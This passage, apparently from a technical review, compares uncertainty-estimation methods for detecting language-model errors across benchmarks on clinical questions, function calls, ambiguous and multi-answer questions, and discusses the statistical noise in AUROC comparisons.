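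The ranking of methods changed least between prompts, more between models and most between questions. A separate test measured how much each method's scores changed as the number of samples grew from two to five. Average word overlap ordered the answers most consistently, followed closely by entropy of the grades, and semantic entropy was the least consistent. This consistency depended mainly on the model. Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, since a constant score would never change.

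The four grade-based scores correlate strongly with one another, and so do scores that use the same similarity measure. A second score from the same family therefore adds little information. A grade-based score and a response-based one might complement each other, but the study did not test combinations.

The benchmark's main weakness is that it reports overall results as average ranks, which don't show how far ahead the best method is in AUROC. It also leaves out every method that uses token probabilities.

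### Clinical questions

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) examined whether results for medicine as a whole hold within each specialty. They used 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties and sorted them into six types, such as diagnosis and treatment. Ten open models wrote free-text answers that included the letter of the chosen option, and that letter determined whether the answer was labeled correct.

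Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, gave the best overall combination of ranking and calibration. The table shows the AUROC for the two reasoning models on the more common specialties:

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.686 | 0.773 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.661 | 0.735 |
| Features of the reasoning text | 0.793 | 0.769 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.861 |

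The third method, which is new, counts the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the model's reasoning, then combines the counts in a regression. It needs no extra samples, but Testoni and Calixto fitted it to correctness labels for 40% of the questions. Its ECE was lower than that of semantic entropy on both models, partly because of this fitting. On s1.1-32B, its AUROC was no better than that of sequence probability.

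The setup favors semantic entropy because this method groups the samples by the chosen letter, which determines whether an answer is correct. Sequence probability covers the full wording of the answer, including any explanation that has no effect on the label.

Reliability varied widely between specialties. With semantic entropy, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.95 on clinical psychology, 0.90 on cardiology, 0.71 on clinical laboratory science and 0.50 on speech-language pathology. Some of this variation is probably noise, since GPT-4.1 got only about six of the 106 clinical psychology questions wrong. On speech-language pathology, every model answered between 27% and 35% of questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while most scored above 70% in the other less common specialties. A faulty answer key is a plausible explanation, in which case the AUROC would be a poor measure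 of the uncertainty method.

The calibration figures for the GPT models also call for caution. For GPT-4.1 on speech-language pathology, the paper reports 0.016 as the average of ECE and the Brier score, so the Brier score is at most 0.032. A Brier score that low is impossible with an AUROC of 0.50 if both metrics use the same confidences and labels.

Results also differed by question type. Questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest, and only Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, got more than 70% of them right. Yet its semantic entropy had the worst ranking and calibration of the models compared on this type. Across all questions, the small Llama 3.2 3B had the highest AUROC, and so the best ranking, but was among the worst calibrated.

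Testoni and Calixto also tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of options instead of a score. It uses held-out questions to choose a cutoff so that the set should contain the correct option 90% of the time.

| Model | Sets containing the correct option | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |

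Llama 3.1 70B's shortfall on the 870 test questions is too large to be chance. The evidence for individual specialties is weaker. OpenBioLLM reached only 86.2% on infectious diseases, but that specialty had about 145 questions, so chance could easily explain the gap from 90%.

The biggest limitation is that every question is multiple choice with four options. Doctors' questions to a chatbot usually don't come with a list of answers, so semantic entropy would have to group free-text answers by meaning.

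### Function calls

A function call is a line of code that a language model writes to make another program do something, such as play a song or transfer money. Ye and colleagues tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Some requests needed one call and others several, and some came with unneeded functions.

Two tool calls can look different but do the same thing. For example, `set_alarm(hour=7, minute=30)` is equivalent to `set_alarm(minute=30, hour=7)`. A program can detect this by converting each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured record of the function and its arguments, and ignoring the order of named arguments. Semantic entropy can group sampled calls whose trees match. The benchmark also labels a model's call as correct or incorrect by comparing its tree with that of the reference call, so it needs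 no judge model.

The table gives the AUROC on all four answerable tasks combined, averaged over the eight models:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 |
| Sequence probability | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy, calls grouped by syntax tree | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, only identical texts grouped | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.68 |
| Length | 0.61 |

The usual method of grouping samples, using a natural-language-inference model, worked badly because whether one sentence entails another is the wrong test for code. On Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 with this method and 0.75 when only identical texts counted as equivalent.

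Ye and colleagues compared sequence probability with the syntax-tree version of semantic entropy on ten sets of tasks. The median difference across models favored sequence probability on all ten, but was statistically significant only on the two sets that included requests none of the available functions could fulfill. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the samples more varied, raised semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.04 on the combined tasks, enough to pass ordinary sequence probability. Drawing ten extra samples therefore had no clear benefit, but the results don't show that semantic entropy is generally worse.

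Function calls allow little variation. Their average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to factual questions in Natural Questions. Ten samples contained 3.4 distinct meanings on average, compared with 6.4 for the factual questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B added an unwanted `year=1882` to a request for the value of a sculpture. All ten samples were equivalent to this wrong call, so semantic entropy detected no uncertainty. Sequence probability still reflected the model's slight uncertainty at the word "year".

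The best score in the table leaves out tokens that the syntax dictates, such as an equals sign. Its advantage in AUROC over ordinary sequence probability was not significant, but a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.091. Most tokens here have a probability near 1, so the product of their probabilities remains usable as a confidence, unlike CCP on long scientific answers.

The benchmark's main weakness is its narrow scope. It covers single requests to fairly small models, while a deployed agent may make dozens of calls that depend on one another. The only sampling methods in the main comparison are based on entropy, so the results don't apply to graph scores such as DegMat or hybrids such as CoCoA.

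### Agreement and conflict with short factual questions

All five benchmarks avoid the hardest part of grading free text by taking their labels from a listed option, a number, a grade, a parsed call or a claim on which two judges agreed. None tests whether an uncertainty score can predict the quality of a report several pages long, which may be accurate in some places, wrong in others and incomplete overall.

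Agreement among samples worked well for scientific answers and clinical questions, as it often does for short factual questions. In both cases a program could find the answer in a long response, so differences in wording did not matter. P(True) did poorly in both benchmarks that included it, one on scientific answers and one on function calls.

The results for semantic entropy differ most clearly from those on short factual questions, where it often beats token probabilities. It had no clear advantage on function calls, and semantic entropy of the full responses came last in the grading benchmark. In that benchmark, simple word overlap also beat the entailment and embedding measures. Sequence probability was among the best methods for function calls but weak for clinical answers.

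## Why the order of methods changes between tasks and models

Different methods did best in the five benchmarks in the previous section, but the benchmarks also used different models, labels and metrics, any of which could explain the disagreement. Agnimo and colleagues ran the same 46 methods and three models on four datasets, so they could change either the dataset or the model while keeping the other fixed.

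One of the datasets, RAGTruth, tests whether a supplied text supports the model's answer. The other three come from HalluLens, a collection of hallucination tests. PreciseWikiQA questions have short factual answers, LongWiki questions call for long answers with many claims, and NonExistentRefusal questions are about things that don't exist, which a model should decline to describe.

### How much the order changes

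Agnimo and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC for each dataset and model, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This statistic considers every pair of methods. If two rankings agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D pairs, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

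| What changes | Mean τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset (same model) | 0.09 to 0.13 | 55% to 57% |
| Model, on LongWiki | 0.71 | 86% |
| Model, on PreciseWikiQA | 0.66 | 83% |
| Model, on RAGTruth | 0.34 | 67% |
| Model, on NonExistentRefusal | 0.30 | 65% |

The better of two methods on one dataset is also the better one on another barely more often than chance. Changing the model has a smaller effect, but it still reverses the order of about a third of the method pairs on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal. The choice of metric matters much less, since rankings by AUROC and by PRR had Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of roughly 0.7 or more.

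Chance accounts for some of the disagreement, because many methods have nearly equal AUROCs. But some methods change far more between datasets than chance can explain. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models:

| Method | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| DegMat (similarity = no contradiction) | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
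| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Semantic Density is among the best methods for short facts but does worse than chance on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal, where AttentionScore does well. AttentionScore ranked in the top three for three of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, but its average rank was 22. Agnimo and colleagues consider CCP and the version of CoCoA based on sequence probability the best compromise between a high average and a steady rank.

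The bottom of the ranking is more stable than the top. Mahalanobis distance and a relative version of it, which subtracts the distance from ordinary web text, were each among the five worst methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. Both measure how unusual the model's internal vectors are for an answer. They may do poorly because a model produces false statements in the same way as true ones, so false statements needn't have unusual vectors.

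An AUROC of 0.27 is well below chance, and reversing the score would raise it to 0.73, higher than any other method's on RAGTruth. But the right direction depends on the model. On NonExistentRefusal, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.26 with Mistral-7B and 0.60 with Llama 2 13B, so reversing the score would raise the AUROC with Mistral but lower it with Llama.

All three models are small and date from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The study also has only one dataset for each kind of error, so it can't separate the effect of the kind of error from the effects of question style, answer length or error rate.

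### What counts as an error

An uncertainty method measures the same property on every task, such as how widely the model spreads its probability, how much its samples disagree, or how it rates its own answer. The errors it has to predict differ:

- On PreciseWikiQA, an error is a wrong fact, often one the model doesn't know. Guessing tends to spread the probability and make the samples disagree, so most families of methods work.
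- On RAGTruth, an error is any passage that the supplied text doesn't support, even a true one. A model may add a detail it knows well, with high probability and in every sample, and the answer still counts as wrong.
- On LongWiki, an error is an answer with too few supported claims, too many unsupported ones, or both.
- On NonExistentRefusal, an error is accepting a false premise. A correct answer is a refusal, and the wording of a refusal can be hard to predict. With Llama 2 13B, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.25, so refusals usually had less predictable tokens than descriptions of invented things.

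A small change in the definition of an error has much less effect. Within RAGTruth, the methods ranked in a very similar order whether the errors contradicted the supplied text or added information not found in it, although the best method sometimes differed.

Answer length also affects the order of methods. Sequence probability leads its length-normalized version, perplexity, by 0.20 on RAGTruth and 0.24 on NonExistentRefusal, where token count alone has an AUROC of about 0.7. On LongWiki, token count is useless and the two methods are almost equal, partly because most answers reached the length limit. With Llama 2 13B, 99.45% of them reached the cap of 256 tokens. A length cap can therefore remove the variation in length that gives sequence probability its advantage.

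The effect of answer length also depends on the model. When Agnimo and colleagues compared RAGTruth answers of similar length, sequence probability and CCP stayed informative on Mistral but not on the two Llama models. AttentionScore became more accurate with length on Llama 2 13B, from an AUROC of 0.50 in one of the five length groups to 0.77 in another, but showed no such trend on Mistral. AttentionScore adds up a term for every token, including those in the prompt, which may explain its rank correlation of 0.61 with token count.

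The way labels are produced can also change the order of methods, even on the same task (see the section on labelling errors).

### Several valid answers

Suppose someone asks a model to name a desert animal, and it assigns a probability of 1/8 to each of eight correct answers. Whichever one it gives has a sequence-probability score of −log(1/8) = 2.08. Suppose the model also assigns a probability of 1/2 to its answer for the year of a battle, which gives a score of −log(1/2) = 0.69. By this score, the animal is three times as uncertain as the year, even though the animal is certain to be correct and the year has an even chance of being wrong.

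Agreement methods have the same problem. If a model guesses evenly among eight animals, two samples will differ seven times out of eight. If it guesses evenly between two years, they will differ only half the time.

A benchmark that mixes such questions can make a method look worse than chance. Suppose it has 100 animal questions and 100 date questions, and on each date question the model is evenly split between the right year and a wrong one. The model answers all the animal questions and 50 of the date questions correctly. All 100 date answers, right or wrong, have a score of 0.69, and all 100 animal answers have a score of 2.08. The AUROC is 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the date questions alone.

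Goloburda and colleagues tested the effect of several valid answers using 539 triplets of related questions. They took questions with lists of accepted answers, used GPT-5 to write three versions of each, and had people check and edit the results:

- The single-answer version adds clues until only one answer on the list fits.
- The multi-answer version asks for any one answer, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War.
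- The ambiguous version removes a necessary detail from the single-answer version, for example by asking about "that building" without naming it.

The versions share a topic, and the models' answers to them had similar lengths, so neither is likely to explain differences between the results. The table gives the PRR of six of the 16 methods, averaged over five models:

| Method | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Single-answer and ambiguous | All three |
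|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence, in a second step | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| CoCoA with mean token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| DegMat | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when the questions had several valid answers, and their order changed. Semantic Density fell from first place to eleventh, stated confidence fell from second place to last, and semantic entropy rose from sixth place to first.

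Goloburda and colleagues explain the drop in the same way as the animal example. A model that divides its probability equally among N valid answers gives each one an uncertainty score of log N. Correct answers therefore score higher than they would on single-answer questions, and their scores overlap more with those of wrong answers.

This doesn't explain why performance dropped most for stated confidence, whose PRR fell from 0.764 to 0.076 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.855 to 0.295 for GPT-4.1. A model that rates its own answer could recognize that a camel is a good answer even if many other animals would also be acceptable.

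Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the five models, account for most of the average drop in PRR for the other methods too. The PRR of sequence probability fell by 0.501 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.210 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.009 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it rose slightly for Qwen 2.5 14B. This pattern fits the log N explanation, because a model can divide its probability among several valid answers only if it has learned them.

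Incorrect labels are another possible cause. A question that accepts any of several answers should be easier, and the three smaller models got more of them right. But accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 94.8% to 91.8% for GPT-4.1. The judge may have marked valid answers from these stronger models wrong because the lists didn't include them. Such errors would lower the score of any method that rightly gave those answers high confidence. The judge rejected only 44 of GPT-4.1's answers to these questions, so even a few mistakes would matter.

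### Missing information

Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect on the scores. When it is unclear which building a question refers to, a model should ask for clarification, but the five models did this or declined to answer in only 23 of 2,695 attempts. In the rest, they chose an interpretation and answered. If most samples use the same interpretation, they agree with each other and their tokens have high probabilities. Goloburda and colleagues found that these answers had lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear questions, although the benchmark counts both as errors.

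Moving the threshold can't correct both problems. A looser threshold would accept more correct answers to multi-answer questions, but also more answers to questions that the model should have queried.

Stated confidence did better on a mix of single-answer and ambiguous questions than on multi-answer questions. It was the best method on this mix for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with a PRR of 0.53 for each. These models' ratings of their answers apparently reflect that some questions are unclear, even though the answers don't mention the problem.

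Whether ambiguity is a sign of error depends on the benchmark's scoring rules. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) includes 100 yes-or-no test questions, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. If the evidence conflicts, both "yes" and "no" count as correct. Qwen3-14B therefore got all the questions with conflicting evidence right, and its reported accuracies imply eight errors on the other 18. A score that rises with ambiguity would do badly on these yes-or-no questions, but well on the ambiguous questions of Goloburda and colleagues, where committing to any answer is an error. The PRR of semantic entropy on the yes-or-no questions was only 0.086.

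Staliūnaitė and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate whether a question is ambiguous and used its estimate to adjust the prediction of errors. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, a set of real search questions, many of them ambiguous, and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA.

The actual ambiguity labels should have helped at least as much as the classifier's estimates, but with them the PRR was only 0.471 on AmbigQA and 0.673 on TriviaQA. The paper attributes this to graded estimates being more useful than yes-or-no labels. Alternatively, the classifier's estimates may carry other information about errors, since its inputs include uncertainty scores and features of the model's internal states. Results for a method based on repeated prompting support this second explanation. On TriviaQA, its PRR rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the classifier's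 estimates but was 0.196 with the actual labels. The correction may still be useful, but it is weak evidence that ambiguity caused the original ranking errors.

### Why the distribution of answers is not enough

A better formula for combining probabilities or samples can't fully solve the problem of questions with several valid answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that the model's distribution over answers lacks the information needed to solve it.

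They assume that each question has a true distribution p* over answers with different meanings. If only one answer is right, p* gives it a probability of 1. The model has its own distribution p, and its expected log loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p*(y) log p(y) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, is called aleatoric uncertainty. It reflects the variety of valid answers and would remain even if the model's distribution p matched p* exactly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) log(p*(y)/p(y)), measures how far p is from p*. It is called epistemic uncertainty, and improving the model can reduce it to 0.

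If a question has one right answer, H(p*) is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is −log p(y*), where y* is the right answer. The entropy of p is then a useful guide to epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers:

- If the entropy is at least 0.50, neither answer can have a probability above 0.80. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least 0.22, whichever answer is right.
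- If the entropy is below 0.50, one answer has a probability of at least 0.80. The epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.22 if that answer is right and at least 1.61 if it is wrong.

A model with a low average loss can't make many mistakes with a loss of 1.61 or more. If its average loss is 0.3 and three quarters of its answers have low entropy, at least 75% of those answers must have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.22 or less. The guarantee becomes weaker as average loss rises.

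Neither argument works when several answers are valid. Suppose we ask a model to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, and it splits its probability evenly between Elsa and Anna. If both answers are equally valid, its epistemic uncertainty is 0. If only one answer were right, the same split would give an epistemic uncertainty of 0.69. Any score computed from p alone is the same in both cases.

Comparing several models has the same weakness. Suppose the true distribution is split evenly between Elsa and Anna. If one model always outputs "Elsa" and another always outputs "Anna", their answers always differ, but the average of their distributions matches the true one exactly.

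To test the theory on real models, Tomov and colleagues had to estimate the true distributions. They counted how often the key words of a question appeared together with each valid answer in English Wikipedia, and used a language-inference model to check that the text stated the fact. Elsa had 188 matches and Anna 91, which gives them estimated probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA, which also supplied the triplets, and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

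Their metric, concordance, is the probability that the question with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. It works like AUROC, with 0.5 as chance. The table gives the range over six models:

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
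| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All the methods did much worse on MAQA, and their order changed. For the three base models, the linear probe was the worst of seven methods on TriviaQA but the best, or tied for best, on MAQA. The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them to predict epistemic uncertainty directly. On the questions with the most varied answers, many scores were higher when the epistemic uncertainty was lower, the opposite of what they should be.

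This target differs from correctness. One MAQA question asks for a component of the fire triangle, and the estimated probabilities are 0.36 for fuel, 0.35 for heat and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time is never wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty is 1.91 because it doesn't reproduce the variety in Wikipedia. This definition partly explains the reversal on the most varied questions, since a model that strongly prefers one answer is necessarily far from a widely spread true distribution.

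The results of Goloburda and colleagues are more relevant to someone who just wants a correct answer. In their tests, the methods did worse on questions with several valid answers, but on average they still ranked answers clearly better than chance.

TriviaQA is also a less clean comparison than the theory requires. Tomov and colleagues treat each of its questions as having one valid answer, but Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% are ambiguous, though the accuracies they report for ambiguous and unambiguous questions imply that their own labels marked nearly half as ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous questions might make the contrast with MAQA even larger.

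### Choosing a method for one task

Judging by the τ values, a comparison of methods on one model was a good guide to their order on another for short facts and long articles, but a poor guide for answers based on a supplied text and for questions about nonexistent things. A developer who needs a method for only one task could therefore rely on such a comparison for some tasks but not others. The developer of a general chatbot needs a method that works across tasks, because users may ask for a date in one message and for an example of a desert animal in the next.

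Even on a single task, a deployed system can differ from the benchmark in ways that affect the scores. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, examined 19 methods with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. They first tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another. For each target share of wrong answers to catch, they set a threshold on 500 labeled answers, applied it to 1,000 TriviaQA answers, and measured how far the share it actually caught was from the target. The table gives the average gap for Llama 3 8B, by the dataset used to set the threshold:

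| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS (weights tokens by importance to the answer) | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Perplexity | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| DegMat | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| AttentionScore | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

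A gap of 0.255 means that a developer who sets a P(True) threshold on math problems to catch 80% of errors might catch only about 55% of errors on trivia. AttentionScore has the smallest gap of all 19 methods when the threshold is set on TriviaQA and the third largest when it is set on GSM8K. Only MARS, semantic entropy and eccentricity had gaps below 0.1 in every test on both models.

A method can have a small gap and still detect errors poorly. For example, if a score is random and has the same distribution on every dataset, a threshold that flags 80% of answers will catch about 80% of the errors on each one. The gap is useful only for comparing methods that also rank answers well.

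Setting thresholds on labeled answers from the intended task solves most of this problem. With thresholds set on TriviaQA itself, 17 of the 19 methods had a gap below 0.05 for Llama 3 8B. For GPT-4o mini, most gaps were somewhat larger, and several were smaller with thresholds from Natural Questions than with thresholds from TriviaQA. Small differences between methods therefore probably mean little.

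Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts but kept the questions the same. Adding three earlier questions and answers, as in a chat, did little or no harm to most methods, with AttentionScore as the main exception. It helped token-probability methods when GPT-4o mini solved math problems after seeing similar ones. One or two typos in a question made little difference.

An instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation did more damage, lowering the PRR of many methods, especially those based on GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. It had less effect on methods that measure agreement among samples. The GPT-4o mini version of this instruction came from an automated search for harmful prompts, so its effect may be larger than that of an ordinary system prompt. But the Llama 3 8B version is a plain request for clear and direct answers, which a company could easily include in its own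 prompt. A developer who changes the system prompt should therefore test the uncertainty method again, even if the model and task stay the same.

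## Statistical noise and averaging over tasks

A benchmark's questions are a sample, and a different sample would give every method a slightly different AUROC. The size of this variation depends mainly on the number of correct answers or the number of wrong answers, whichever is smaller, and much less on the total number of questions.

### The size of the smaller group

Suppose 40 of 2,000 answers are correct. The AUROC is then computed over 78,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, but each correct answer appears in 1/40 of them, so a single correct answer can shift the AUROC by as much as 0.025. With 1,000 correct answers, the largest possible shift is 0.001.

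Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper on AUROC gives a standard formula for the standard error, the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. For an AUROC of A, with n_w wrong and n_c correct answers,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_c − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_w × n_c)

Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty than a random correct one, and Q₂ is the probability that one wrong answer has higher uncertainty than two correct ones. The paper approximates them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which is exact if the scores follow exponential distributions and a rough guide otherwise. For an AUROC of 0.80:

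| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,960 | 0.027 | ±0.052 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 | ±0.019 |
| 40 | 100,000 | 0.026 | ±0.051 |
| 140 | 140 | 0.026 | ±0.052 |

Adding 98,000 wrong answers to the first set barely helps, while 280 evenly divided answers are about as informative as the original 2,000.

The formula agrees well with an estimate from real data. One task in Ye and colleagues' function-calling benchmark has 200 requests, of which the models got about 20 wrong. For sequence probability's AUROC of 0.76, the formula gives a standard error of 0.064. Ye and colleagues estimated 0.065 for a typical model by resampling the data. Every method except answer length had an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.76 on this task, so the results for any one model are weak evidence of how these methods rank.

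Correct answers can be very scarce. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 16 methods on GSM8K's math problems with models that had to answer directly, without written reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B apparently got only about 2% right, since most methods have an AURC between 0.97 and 0.98, and a ranking near chance has an AURC close to the error rate. Nine of the results are:

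| Method | AUROC | Printed error |
|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Sequence probability | 0.473 | 0.050 |
| Semantic Density | 0.461 | 0.044 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.459 | 0.045 |
| EigV | 0.457 | 0.040 |
| DegMat | 0.457 | 0.040 |
| MARS | 0.394 | 0.053 |
| Perplexity | 0.387 | 0.055 |
| BSDetector (agreement plus self-assessment) | 0.347 | 0.033 |

The ranking of the methods from sequence probability to DegMat could easily be due to chance. But BSDetector's score is more than four standard errors below 0.5, so on these problems it does tend to rate wrong answers as more certain than correct ones. On TriviaQA, where the same model had far more correct answers, the standard errors are only 0.004 to 0.008.

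P(True) and stated confidence have the smallest errors of the 16 methods on GSM8K, 0.026 and 0.019, but they probably shouldn't be ranked with the other methods. Both have an AURC of 0.87, although P(True) ranks answers worse than chance. This suggests that Ou and colleagues scored these two on different answers from the rest, and that roughly one in eight of those answers was correct.

A tiny error can also mean that a method is useless. On HumanEval's programming problems, a token-probability score called MaxTokProb had an AUROC of 0.500 with an error of 0.000 for Qwen3-4B. A constant score would produce this result on any sample of questions.

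### Comparing two methods on the same answers

The standard errors of two methods don't directly show whether one is better than the other. If a sample happens to contain many confident mistakes, both methods look bad on it, and the gap between them may hardly change. What matters is the error of the difference:

SE_difference² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

Here r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples of questions. In the earlier example, with 40 correct answers, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.027. If the AUROCs were uncorrelated, their difference would have a standard error of 0.038, and a gap of 0.04 would be weak evidence that one method is better. With r = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.017, and the same gap is fairly strong evidence.

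The paired bootstrap estimates the sampling error in the difference between two methods' AUROCs without a formula. From a benchmark of 2,000 answers, a program draws 2,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes both methods' AUROCs on this draw and records the difference. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval, and the evidence favors one method if the interval excludes 0. Drawing separate samples for the two methods would lose the benefit of pairing.

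Agnimo and colleagues used this procedure with 1,000 draws. Pairing should help a good deal in their benchmark, because several of the best methods rank answers very similarly. Averaged over the twelve combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between any two of sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and the version of CoCoA based on sequence probability is at least 0.78.

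The bootstrap measures only the variation that comes from which questions are in the test set. It leaves out the variation between judges, covered in the section on labelling errors, and can't show whether a result would hold for another model. Ye and colleagues checked for consistency across models by applying a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to their eight models. The test takes the difference between two methods' scores on each model, ranks the differences by absolute size, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences.

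The test also shows when an average depends on a few models. Sequence probability restricted to meaningful tokens beats ordinary sequence probability by an average of 0.02 across models on the combined tasks. But the median difference is zero to three decimal places, so at most half the models can account for the lead.

### Dozens of methods

Testing many methods produces impressive results by luck. Suppose 46 methods all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and their measured AUROCs have independent errors with a standard error of 0.027. The highest measured AUROC will be about 0.86 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because all the methods score the same answers, the top method's expected lead over the average method falls from 0.06 to 0.03. That is still as large as many improvements that papers report.

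Comparing every pair of 46 methods takes 1,035 tests. If no method were really better than another, about 52 of these tests would still find a significant difference at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the gap needed for significance from 2.0 to about 4.1 standard errors. This correction is strict, especially when the methods are closely related. A researcher can avoid most of the correction by naming one new method and one baseline in advance, or by picking the winner on half of the questions and testing it on the other half.

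Tests across only a few models often can't reach significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. With eight models, the smallest p-value the Wilcoxon test can produce is 2/2⁸, or 0.008, and only when the same method wins on every model. That is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for more than six comparisons. Ye and colleagues report 30 such tests. Three have p-values below 0.05, and one or two would be expected by chance. They rightly advise readers to consider the size of the differences as well as the p-values.

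### Choices that move the results

Sampling error at least has a formula. The experimenters' choices don't, and they can shift AUROC by just as much. Ye and colleagues varied the sampling settings for semantic entropy with calls grouped by syntax tree. At a temperature of 1 and with ten samples, this method had an AUROC of 0.74 on the combined tasks, compared with 0.76 for sequence probability. Changing one setting at a time had these effects:

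| Setting | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Temperature 1.5 | +0.04 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.00 |
| Temperature 3 | −0.01 |
| 5 samples | −0.03 |
| 20 samples | +0.02 |
| 30 samples | +0.03 |
| 40 samples | +0.03 |

The best temperature depends on the requests. When the test included requests that no available function could fulfill, raising the temperature to 1.5 hardly helped.

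These numbers also show how a new method can beat a baseline only because the baseline was not tuned. Suppose one paper introduces semantic entropy with syntax trees and a temperature of 1.5, and reports that it beats ordinary sequence probability by 0.78 to 0.76. Another paper introduces sequence probability for meaningful tokens and compares it with semantic entropy at its usual temperature, grouping only identical texts. It reports that the new method wins by 0.78 to 0.72. Both results would be accurate, even though the two methods score the same when both are tuned. A fair comparison searches over the baseline's settings as thoroughly as the new method's, and chooses all settings on questions not used for the final evaluation.

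Changing the similarity model can affect results more than changing the temperature. On Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy's score rose by 0.15 when exact text matching replaced a language-inference model. By contrast, the methods in the main comparison, excluding length, differ by at most 0.08 in their averages on the combined tasks.

The prompt affects both how the methods perform and how noisy the results are. Qwen3-1.7B got very few GSM8K questions right when it had to answer directly. A prompt that allowed written reasoning would probably have produced many more correct answers and therefore a more precise AUROC, but the AUROC would have been measured on a different set of errors.

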